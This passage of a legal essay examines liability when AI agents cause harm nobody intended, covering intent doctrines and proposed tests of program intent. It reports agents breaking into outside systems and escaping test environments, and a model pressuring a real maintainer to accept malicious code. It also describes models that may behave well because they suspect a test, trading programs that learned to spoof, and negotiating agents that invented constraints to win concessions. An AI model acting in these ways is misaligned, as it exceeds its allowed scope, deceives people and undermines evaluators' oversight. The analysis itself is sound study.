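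The most far-reaching proposal is to drop the requirement of an agreement and make firms liable for the high prices themselves. Garra simulated a version of this by charging the agents expected damages that grew with the overcharge, which brought prices close to the competitive level even under the instructions that had raised them most. In a real market, a court would have to estimate the competitive price, which is known in a simulation, from disputed evidence about costs and demand. A firm could not be sure in advance which prices were lawful, and firms that charged high prices because their products were scarce or unusually good could also have to pay damages.

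Combining a test with a knowledge rule would answer some of these objections. If a regulator tested the programs in a market and told each seller that its program was punishing price cuts, a seller who changed nothing could no longer claim ignorance. The seller would also know what to change, which it could not learn from a rule against high prices. Legislators would still have to justify penalizing a seller for using software to do what a manager may lawfully do by hand. The best justification is probably that programs may be able to do it in far more markets than people can, but the German petrol study is still the main field evidence for that.

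## What the law uses when nobody intended the act

Cartel law has no good answer when pricing programs learn to keep prices high, but a manager may lawfully do the same thing by hand. The problem is more serious when a software agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. The difficulty can be put as a short argument:

1. The offence requires someone to have intended the act, or at least to have known about it.
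2. In law, a program cannot intend or know anything.
3. None of the people who built, deployed or used the program intended the act or knew about it.
4. So nobody committed the offence.

Scholars call the result a responsibility gap. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) separates crimes people commit with AI from acts an AI system carries out unpredictably on its own. Law professors Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch call such an act a "hard AI crime" if nobody can trace it to a person's wrongdoing.

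The law is sometimes right to hold nobody criminally liable for harm that nobody intended. If the wind blows a ladder through a shop window, for example, nobody has committed criminal damage. Software is different because people choose to run it and profit from what it does. A company could make money from thousands of acts that would be crimes if its staff did them, even though nobody there planned any of them.

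Few lawyers want to close the gap by rejecting premise 2 and punishing the program. Coco argues that punishment makes little sense for something that cannot suffer or feel guilt. Most proposals either reject premise 3 by finding a guilty person or change premise 1 by requiring less than intent.

### Learning systems and the failure of intent tests

Bathaee (2018) gave an early and detailed account of the problem in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*. A learning system may be a black box, meaning people cannot fully understand how it reaches its decisions or predict them. In a neural network, each decision is spread across thousands of simple units, and no single unit holds a distinct part of it. Other methods classify data by drawing a boundary through it. With two variables, such as height and weight, the boundary is a line on a graph, but nobody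 can picture it with a thousand variables.

Bathaee's central example is a trading program told to maximise profit. Its creators may not know in advance whether it will do so by manipulating the market, and a court may be unable to tell afterwards. He argues that several kinds of legal test then fail:

- If a law asks whether someone meant to cause a result, such as a false price, the program's conduct may reveal nothing about its user's aims.
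- If a law examines someone's reasons, as parts of constitutional and antitrust law do, nobody can state the program's reasons.
- If a claimant must prove intent to bring a claim at all, as in some discrimination cases against the government, the claim cannot start.

Tests of causation are similarly hard to apply, because many depend on what a person could foresee. Investors who sue over a false statement usually have to show that they relied on it. If an investor's program chose the shares for reasons he cannot discover, he may be unable to show reliance.

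Two simulation studies suggest that the trading program in Bathaee's example is realistic. Takanobu Mizuta (2020), in *Can an AI perform market manipulation at its own discretion?*, trained a program by a method that tries many strategies, keeps the most profitable ones and recombines them. Mizuta did not design the program to manipulate the market, but the best strategy it found was manipulation. David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) examined spoofing, the crime for which Michael Coscia went to prison. Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand and trained another program to recognise its pattern of orders. He then replaced the spoofer with a learning system rewarded only for profit, which learned to spoof on its own.

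Both studies used simplified markets, so neither can show how often real trading systems behave this way. But anyone who deployed a system like Byrd's could truthfully say they had asked it only to make a profit.

Bathaee puts too much weight on opacity. The real obstacle is that the user delegated the choice of method and could not predict what the system would choose. The Q-learning programs in the pricing experiments keep everything they have learned in a table that anyone can print out, but that table contains no human plan to keep prices high. Premise 3 would hold even for a perfectly transparent learning system, because the human intent would still be missing.

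Other scholars object that the black-box view distracts from human decisions. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that the main difficulty in civil cases is that the human contributions to a harm are widely distributed. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, points out that people select the data, design the system, and train, test and tune it. A court that cannot find that anyone intended the act can still examine those decisions.

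### Looking for a guilty person

The oldest challenge to premise 3 is the doctrine of innocent agency, which treats a person who uses someone blameless to commit a crime as having committed it himself. In an English case from 1840, Catherine Michael gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, said it was medicine and told her to give the baby a dose. The nurse decided the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on a shelf. A five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal amount, and Michael was guilty of murder.

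The child's part in the death was an accident, but that made no difference because Michael had wanted the baby to die. By the same reasoning, someone who sets a program to steal a rival's customer list cannot escape liability by showing that it used a method he had never heard of. Strictly, the *Model Penal Code* applies this rule only to an innocent "person", but a court can reach the same result by treating the program as a tool. In one of Coco's examples, which involves both innocent people and a machine, a cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals for military targets, and the enemy's soldiers deploy it without knowing this.

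Innocent agency therefore stops people from hiding a criminal purpose behind software. It does nothing if the user had no such purpose.

Courts can apply wilful blindness when a person has avoided finding out what a program does. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required both that the defendant believe a fact probably exists and that the defendant take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. A trading firm would be in a similar position if its engineers suspected that a program was spoofing and switched off the reports that would have confirmed it.

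This doctrine does not cover a firm that never looked because it never suspected anything. It substitutes only for knowledge, so it cannot establish the intent to cancel that the spoofing statute requires. It also works poorly for agents that might misbehave in many ways, because a deployer may be sure that its agent will sometimes break rules without believing that any particular break-in is probable.

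Recklessness requires only that the deployer knowingly took a serious risk. In one of Coco's examples, a general knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before, but he dismisses the concerns and deploys it in a city, where it destroys a school. This would be a strong case under a statute that accepts recklessness, but international courts have generally required a higher level of fault for most crimes.

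Prosecutors have found recklessness hard to prove against companies that make dangerous technology. Just Security gives two examples. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives knew of the design flaw and ignored it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company testing it and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

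The wording of hacking statutes is a further obstacle. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes recklessly causing damage, but only if the person first accessed the computer intentionally and without authorization. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also punishes some reckless damage, but only if the person knew the act was unauthorized. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap here and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real harm online should be an offence. Financial law covers recklessness somewhat better. The CFTC's general rule against manipulation applies to reckless conduct, although the agency has said that recklessness is not enough for spoofing.

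A recklessness standard can also put careful companies at greater legal risk than careless ones, because a developer that tests its agents thoroughly will learn about their dangers and then risks liability if it releases them. A developer that tests nothing may be merely negligent, and so guilty of no serious crime. The law can correct this only by also penalising the failure to test.

### Negligence and the duty to supervise

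In a civil claim for negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss. The claim doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it suits software agents well. But deciding what counts as reasonable care is hard because the technology is changing so quickly.

A company can be at fault even if it did what everyone else in its industry did, which is the usual defence. The classic authority is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios then, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Byrd's experiment offers a precaution of this kind for trading firms. When he used his recogniser to penalise orders that looked like spoofing, the learning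 system stopped spoofing and still made money, although less than before.

In negligence cases, courts also often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses, and a near miss gives nobody a claim. Criminal law uses negligence sparingly, mostly when someone has died.

Duties of supervision can apply even if nobody has suffered a loss. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Nobody had wanted the trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Before trading opened that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault, but nobody acted on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and it did not have to show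 that anyone at the firm had a guilty state of mind.

American law sometimes makes poor supervision a crime. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company food warehouse. It was enough that he had the authority to prevent the problem and did not. He was fined $250, and courts would probably not accept such a rule if it carried long prison terms.

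The main weakness of supervisory duties is that a legislature or regulator must create them industry by industry. Brokers have them, but most companies that deploy software agents do not. International criminal law makes commanders responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but this rule is little help because a program cannot commit a crime.

Bathaee would make supervision part of the general law. If a person makes the decisions and a program only assists, he would leave the existing tests of intent mostly as they are. If the program acts on its own, liability would depend on how transparent it was, how its creators or users had constrained it, and how closely they had watched it. This is sensible, but it amounts to a more detailed law of negligence, because it replaces a test of what someone intended with a test of how careful they were.

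### Product liability and strict liability

A person injured by a defective product can often sue its maker without proving that any particular employee was careless. American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, as Gervais and Nay explain, so claimants had to prove negligence. Recent decisions have begun to change this. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about the design of a chatbot app to proceed.

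But American product law treats faulty designs much like negligence. The claimant generally has to identify a foreseeable risk and a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced it. The law also applies to products that a company has sold or distributed. OpenAI had not sold anybody the models that broke into Hugging Face, since it was testing them itself.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and does not require claimants to prove fault. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

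Strict liability goes furthest, because the defendant must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts already apply it to a few dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Bathaee objects that strict liability works by encouraging people to take precautions or buy insurance, which they cannot do if they cannot foresee what a program will do.

This objection seems weak. A company can give its agent less access, run it less often or keep it switched off without predicting any particular accident. Insurers also set prices from how often losses occur, without knowing which drivers will crash. A better objection is that strict liability could discourage useful software whose benefits go mostly to other people. It could also bankrupt a small firm after a single rare event.

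Strict liability is much harder to defend for serious crimes. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man collected old bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them as scrap, believing the government had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for stealing government property because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he intended to steal.

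### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin make the best-known argument for giving up the search for intent. They accept that AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, and worry that laws requiring intent could therefore shield people who use such programs from liability. They propose applying objective standards to the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI. A court could presume that they intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, hold them to a duty of reasonable care, or hold them strictly liable.

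Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law requires intent. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin explain that this rule protects human liberty and keeps people from being too frightened to discuss public affairs. A language model has no liberty to protect, and nobody can frighten it into silence. They would therefore compare a model that invents a damaging story to a defective product rather than a reckless journalist. Courts would ask whether the companies involved had taken measures such as filtering the model's output.

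They make a similar proposal for copyright. A court would ask whether the company had done enough to reduce infringement overall, instead of comparing each output with the work it allegedly copies. If the company had, its practices would count as fair use.

One objection is that the liability still falls on people, who do have liberty to protect. A newspaper or blogger who publishes something a model helped write is exercising freedom of speech, and a strict standard might discourage them from publishing. Ayres and Balkin could answer that a duty of reasonable care leaves room for such speech, and that answer is probably good enough in a dispute over money.

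It is less convincing for serious crimes. *DPP v Smith* adopted a similar presumption, which English law soon abandoned. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a homicide conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. The jury might have taken this to mean that the prosecution did not have to prove intent. Those who want to keep the intent requirement for serious crimes can add that the public understands a fraud conviction to mean that someone cheated, which would be untrue of an engineer who was careless with a program's settings.

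Gervais and Nay object that Ayres and Balkin underestimate how often the law already constructs intent from outward conduct. If courts treat everything an agent does as a risk, they can distinguish an agent that deceives someone over several days from one that accidentally crashes a website only by how likely and how harmful each event was. Gervais and Nay would let a court treat the deception as intentional for some purposes.

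Ayres and Balkin's approach is better for compensation and regulation, and most of their examples come from civil law. Where a person could go to prison, it would be safer to keep the intent requirement and add a separate, lesser offence of recklessly deploying a dangerous system, so that a conviction accurately describes what the person did.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI's test of July 2026 is useful for comparing these substitutes because nobody involved seems to have wanted what happened. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left their internet access on and had turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations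 in nine of 43 runs. These actions included the attempt to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

The maintainer refused. AISI (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm but still treated it as serious.

Leaving aside any immunity a government body may have, innocent agency does not apply, because nobody at AISI was using the model to attack the project. Wilful blindness doesn't fit either, because AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

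Whether AISI was reckless is a closer question. AISI explains that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved, so its staff had considered that risk. But AISI also says it did not anticipate that a model would use the internet to act against real people, and a person cannot consciously disregard a risk he never thought of. What the staff had read by 25 July would matter, because OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models that month.

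There is more evidence of negligence, most of it from AISI's own report. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had no monitoring designed to watch these runs in real time, and it had not specifically told the agent to avoid deceiving people or misusing its internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable unless it exceeded its scope. AISI's best defence is that such configurations were common practice, but that defence failed in the tugboat case. Even if AISI was negligent, the maintainer would probably have no claim for damages, because the attack did no damage.

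A court would also have to ask whether better instructions would have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for AISI in simulated versions of the incident. They put as many as 16 pieces of information in the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though, when asked separately, it usually acknowledged that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. An explicit prohibition would probably have helped, but AISI could not have relied on it completely. Asking the model beforehand whether an attack would be wrong would have been a poor precaution.

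Anthropic might share the responsibility. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend, needed instructions against such conduct. In effect, AISI relied on Anthropic's training to keep the model from acting this way. Anthropic could reply that AISI chose to connect the model to the open internet. Coco calls this the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

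The position will be different for anyone who repeats the test. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
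| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

An evaluator who now gave Mythos 5 the same freedom on the real internet would find it hard to deny recklessness. A prosecutor might even argue that the evaluator acted knowingly, because at least one attempt would be practically certain over ten independent runs. If each run has a 60 per cent chance of an attempt, the chance of no attempt in all ten is about 1 in 10,000.

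But the law does not usually treat statistical certainty this way. A company that builds enough skyscrapers can be practically certain that a worker will die on one of them, and nobody calls it a murderer. The usual explanation is that the building is worthwhile and the company takes proper precautions. An evaluator who left out an obvious precaution could not rely on that explanation.

The low figures for newer models give their deployers less protection than they seem to. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's later models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which may be why they behaved well. A company that knew this and still relied on the low figures might be disregarding a risk that the researchers had described. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of its runs the model concluded that the results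 it was seeing were fabricated.

### A draft US law and the European investigations

Some American legislators want to hold AI developers liable without proof of intent. The SAFE AI Act would cover models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). On 4 December 2026 it was still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Under such a law, Hugging Face could seek compensation from OpenAI without showing what anyone at OpenAI knew. AISI's test would be a harder case because the developer would be liable, even though AISI turned off the safeguards and left the internet connection open.

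The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment, while Anthropic says a misconfiguration had connected its models to the open internet. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act allows these fines for negligent as well as intentional breaches, so the Commission would have to show that the companies breached a duty under the Act, such as the duty to assess and reduce serious risks, but not that anyone intended a break-in. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers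 this kind of testing, The Next Web reported in October.

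## Tests for whether a program itself acts with intent

The substitutes for intent all concern the people around the program, but some researchers have defined intent so that an investigator can look for it in the program itself. Their definitions cover functional intent, which depends only on how a system behaves and what it would do if circumstances differed. The researchers don't claim that software has experiences or deserves blame. A workable definition would weaken the premise that a program cannot intend anything, at least in this limited sense.

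### What the program would otherwise have done

An agent that acts to get a result would have acted differently if the result had not depended on its action. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) formalizes this idea by assuming that an agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs about what causes what. An investigator who knows the payoffs and beliefs can then calculate what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

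In simplified symbols, let V(a) be the expected payoff of the action the agent chose. Let V(b, Oₐ) be the expected payoff of an alternative, b, if the outcomes in a set O still turned out as they would have under a. The agent intends to affect the outcomes in O if:

1. V(a) ≤ V(b, Oₐ) for at least one alternative b, and
2. no smaller part of O, including the empty set, meets the first condition.

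Under the first condition, an agent that is sure of getting those outcomes anyway has no reason to prefer *a*. The second condition excludes by-products. The definition uses sets of outcomes because an agent can have several reasons that are each sufficient. A bomber who profits equally from the deaths of two people at a table would still plant the bomb if one of them were certain to die anyway, but would have no reason to if both were.

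The corn market from the discussion of spoofing illustrates this. A trading program has to buy five contracts, or 25,000 bushels, and corn is trading at $3.05 a bushel. The program can offer 200 contracts for sale as decoys, 50 at each price from $3.04 down to $3.01. This pushes the price down to $3.00 and saves the program $1,250. If other traders accepted all the decoys, the program would lose $25,000 by selling corn worth $3.05 for less. It cancels the decoys so quickly that this happens only 1 per cent of the time, for an expected cost of $250.

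| Action | Saving on the purchase | Expected loss on decoys | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place decoys and cancel them | $1,250 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Place no decoys | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Place decoys and leave them | $1,250 | $25,000 | −$23,750 |

The program chooses the first action. Suppose the price were going to fall to $3.00 anyway. Placing no decoys would save the program $1,250 at no risk, which is better than $1,000, so it would stop placing them. It therefore intends the price to fall.

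Suppose also that a farmer sells ten contracts at that moment and receives $2,500 less because of the fall. This loss is a side effect, because the program's payoff does not include the farmer's money. If the farmer were going to lose $2,500 anyway but the price the program paid stayed at $3.05, the program would still gain nothing without decoys, so it would place them as before.

The crime of spoofing requires an intent to cancel, and whether the test finds one depends on which alternative the program's action is compared with. If the only alternative is to place no decoys, the test finds no intent to cancel, because without decoys the program gains nothing from cancellation. If the alternative is to leave the decoys in place, the test does find intent, because leaving them would also be worth $1,000 if the exchange were certain to remove them just as the program does.

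Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the investigator choose which alternatives to consider, and they accept that people may disagree about the right model. In a trial, each side's expert would make that choice. A sensible rule for spoofing would be to include among the alternatives the lawful version of the conduct, a large order that stays open for anyone to accept.

The result also depends on which variables the model uses. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley onto a loop, where hitting one man will stop it from killing five others. If the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, the bystander intends only the collision, since that is what stops the trolley. If the model treats them as one event, he intends the death. A court would have to decide how to model such events before anyone could calculate intent.

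### Side effects in criminal law

The law does not always excuse a side effect such as the farmer's loss. In a Law Commission example, someone bombs a plane wanting only the insurance money. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the bomber still kills the passengers knowingly, and English law calls this oblique intent. A jury may find an intent to kill if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) shows that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account and a related one do not classify the passengers' deaths as directly intended, and extends both to cover oblique intent.

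Ashton's own definitions start from criminal law. A program directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted otherwise.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, its action can cause the result.
- It aims at the result, either explicitly or because it passed over an alternative that was less likely to cause it.

Any step that the program must bring about to reach an intended result is also directly intended.

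The second way of showing an aim is too broad, although Ashton defends it as reflecting how courts infer an aim from conduct. The bomber could have left the bomb at home, which would have been less likely to kill anyone, so on this test he directly intends the deaths after all. A driver who could have taken the train would directly intend any crash he knew was possible. Direct intent would then include nearly everything that Ashton's separate definition of oblique intent is meant to cover.

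A program obliquely intends a side effect if it considers that effect almost certain to result from its action, or almost certain to follow if it achieves its aim. Suppose a man plants a bomb for some purpose other than killing, but the explosion his plan depends on would almost certainly kill people. If the bomb has only one chance in ten of exploding, the deaths are unlikely when he plants it. He still obliquely intends them, because they are almost certain if his plan works. This is true even if the bomb turns out to be a dud, because intent depends on what he believed when he acted.

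Ashton expects programs to cause unlawful harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, which makes this definition the most useful of the set. It may also be the hardest to apply, because a program cannot consider a side effect almost certain if it has never represented it, however obvious the effect would be to a person. A trading program rewarded only for profit need not learn anything about farmers' losses. Ashton notes that some learning systems make no explicit predictions about the results of their actions. The Q-learning programs in the pricing experiments, for example, store only estimates of their own future profits.

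The third kind, ulterior intent, is an intent to do something later. The program must foresee a situation in which it would act with intent and already be committed to acting that way if the situation arises. Spoofing has this structure, and Michael Coscia's cancellation rules were such a commitment. Commitment is easier to prove for software than for people, because a program that stops learning once it is released has a fixed response to every situation. Ashton notes an awkward consequence, which is that releasing the program might already count as an attempt if one of those responses would be a crime.

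### Testing a program from outside

These definitions depend on what a program believes and values, which is hard to discover in a large learning system. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a version that requires only observation. The investigator arranges for an outcome to happen whatever the program does, and watches whether the program then acts differently. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting.

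Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first identify which variables an agent intends to affect, then define the intended result as the best one the agent considers possible. Suppose a video app's recommendation program is rewarded for viewing time. It gets the most reward if the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot influence whether that happens. The older definition implies that the program intends the user to fall asleep and does not intend the ordinary viewing that its recommendations cause. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can influence.

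An experiment with the video game CoinRun illustrates the outside test. Researchers trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end as usual, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. A second program, trained with coins in many places, would have looked the same on the original levels, but it gave up the run once it had a coin in front of it.

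Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. They told the model to get a user to say "banana", and it gave hints about yellow fruit. The hints stopped if the user mentioned a banana without prompting, but continued if the user mentioned an apple. One would expect this pattern if the model intended the user to say "banana" specifically.

Another result was doubtful. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had wanted the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence was meant to change one fact but also gave the model a warning, which is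 a risk in any test that rewords prompts.

The test could still help with real incidents. Unlike a human defendant's decision, an agent's decision can be rerun, so an investigator could give the agents that broke into Hugging Face the benchmark's solutions and see whether they still broke in. If they didn't, this would be good evidence that they had broken in to get the solutions. Because language models vary from run to run, the investigator would need to compare break-in rates over many runs.

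### Fifty obstructed tasks and a hundred negotiations

In 2026, researchers proposed tests for general signs of purpose instead of the reason for one act. Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents show the behaviour from which courts infer intent in people. In the first, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system. Across 50 trials, it faced obstacles in random order and of varying severity: missing software components, denied file permissions, network conflicts and corrupted settings.

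The agent never switched to a different goal in the 50 trials. It rarely repeated a failed command and usually tried another method. It finished most often when all four kinds of failure were present, apparently because small repairs could not work and it had to start again, sometimes in another programming language. In several trials that counted as giving up, it had written a complete program that could not run in the sabotaged environment.

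In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One agent's goals were a low price, flexibility and access to the source code, and the other's were revenue and protection for its intellectual property. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds. The agents proposed terms that their instructions did not mention and, without being told to bluff, invented budget limits and cost constraints to win concessions.

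Gervais and Nay use these results to support five factors for deciding when a court should treat a program's conduct as intentional:

- how far the program chooses its own methods;
- whether it keeps to a goal despite obstacles;
- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour;
- how risky the setting is, for example whether it deals with children or patients.

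Only the first two factors are evidence of purpose. The others are reasons for holding somebody responsible. The fourth is an odd sign of intent, since a court does not treat the lack of an explanation for a person's act as evidence that he acted deliberately. The fifth could make the same behaviour intentional in a hospital but not in a warehouse. Gervais and Nay accept such variation because they treat intent as a legal tool. But it would be clearer to call the result of applying all five factors liability, since the court would mostly be deciding who should pay.

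The experiments are also weaker evidence than the main result suggests. An agent that changed its goal in 5 per cent of all such tasks would still have about an 8 per cent chance of showing no changes in 50 trials. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation with little human direction. Gervais and Nay present this as a further illustration of autonomy, but it also means that an AI system initially judged whether an AI agent had kept to its goal.

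Nay runs a company that sells legal AI, so he has a commercial interest in how the law treats AI agents. It is unclear whether the article serves that interest. Evidence that agents are persistent and resourceful may help to sell them, but the article's main proposal would make the companies that build and use agents responsible for more of what the agents do.

### The Functional Intentionality Test

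Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose giving each system a score. Their Functional Intentionality Test, or FIT, rates a system from 0 to 4 on five qualities: purpose (P), foresight (F), volition (V), temporal commitment (T) and coherence (C). Volition means starting actions without a prompt, and temporal commitment means keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions. The score is the average:

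FIT score = (P + F + V + T + C) ÷ 5

The average places the system at one of five levels.

| Level | FIT score |
|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 to just under 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 to just under 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 to just under 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 or more |

Chiappetta and Mahari give the example of a hypothetical program that drafts commercial contracts for a lawyer. It proposes clauses, anticipates legal and financial risks, revises drafts without being asked and keeps them consistent. They give it a score of about 3.0, which puts it at level 3. They would require the lawyer to approve important clauses and would limit what the program can change or carry over between drafts. Developers can lower a system's score by reducing its memory, planning or freedom to act, and Chiappetta and Mahari think many systems should stay at level 1 or 2.

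They do not give the five ratings behind the 3.0, and very different systems could receive that score. A program rated 3 on every quality scores 3.0, but so does one rated 4 for purpose, volition and commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight. The second program pursues goals energetically without foreseeing the consequences, and the law would treat that very differently from acting with foresight. The contract drafter's score is also exactly on a boundary. If one rater took one point off one quality, the score would drop to 2.8 and the program would fall to level 2.

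Chiappetta and Mahari describe FIT as a proposal, not a validated benchmark. They have not shown that different raters would agree, or that higher scores predict more harm or more trouble in assigning responsibility. They also warn that a system might imitate purposeful behaviour during a test. If a high score brought legal duties, however, developers would have an incentive to make their systems look less purposeful during tests. That may not be difficult, since AISI's researchers found that some recent models often identify their situation as a possible test.

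For a court, a bigger problem is that FIT describes a system's general capacity. A person with foresight and a steady purpose can still knock over a vase by accident. FIT may help a company decide how closely to supervise an agent, but a score of 3.0 cannot show whether the contract program put a harmful clause into a particular draft on purpose.

### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang use a program's apparent purpose only as evidence about people. Under their framework, Operational Agency, a court would treat a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as evidence of how much care its makers took. The court would then draw a graph of how the developer, the company that adapted the model, the deployer and the user each contributed to the harm. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the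 court looks through the program to the people behind it.

Evidence that a program pursues a goal would include the reward used to train it and the examples used to adjust it. A developer's decision to reward a program for getting around copyright protections would be direct evidence of an intent to infringe. An instruction to maximise user engagement regardless of the consequences would suggest recklessness or negligence if it foreseeably produced harmful content.

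Mukherjee and Chang apply Judge Learned Hand's formula to safety features. Under the formula, a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A company that declined to spend $20,000 to remove a 5 per cent chance of a $1 million loss would be at fault, because the expected loss was $50,000. The program's own risk estimates could supply the probability.

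This framework fits into existing law more easily than the others because it doesn't require proof that a program intended anything. But its first part has the same weakness as other inferences from design. The reward given to David Byrd's trading system, which taught itself to spoof, would show only that its owner wanted a profit. Mukherjee and Chang's treatment of foresight helps more, but it can go too far. They would treat a developer as knowing the risks reflected in its training data, which for a model trained on much of the internet could include nearly every risk anyone has written about. At most, the training data shows what the developer should have known, which can support a finding of negligence but not of actual knowledge.

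### Simple machines that pass

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room is cold. If something else is certain to keep the room at 20 degrees, the thermostat leaves the heating off, so it intends to warm the room according to Ward and colleagues' outside test. They admit that this version of their definition may cover "a very broad range of systems", and they consider it more suitable for systems that more closely resemble a rational agent. Their proof that it agrees with the version based on beliefs and goals assumes an agent that always responds optimally to changes and alters its behaviour only when it gains from it. It is unclear how closely language models fit that description.

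Persistence is an even weaker sign of intent. A car's satnav finds a new route after every closed road or wrong turn, and it never changes the destination, however many trials it is given. The agents in Gervais and Nay's experiment also showed no change of goal, but that alone is little evidence of intent. They differ from a satnav in their range of methods, which included ones they invented themselves.

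A defender of functional intent can accept that a satnav intends to reach the destination, since nothing of legal importance follows. That is a fair answer if the test is about one particular outcome, because the legal question is whether a defendant meant to cause this death or cancel this order, not whether he pursues goals in general. The counterfactual definitions test for this directly, despite their trouble with variables and alternatives, whereas FIT and the persistence experiment mostly measure what a system is capable of. A court that wanted evidence of a program's intent would do better to rerun the program with the harmful outcome already assured than to rely on its score on a capability test.

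### What would follow if the program cannot be liable

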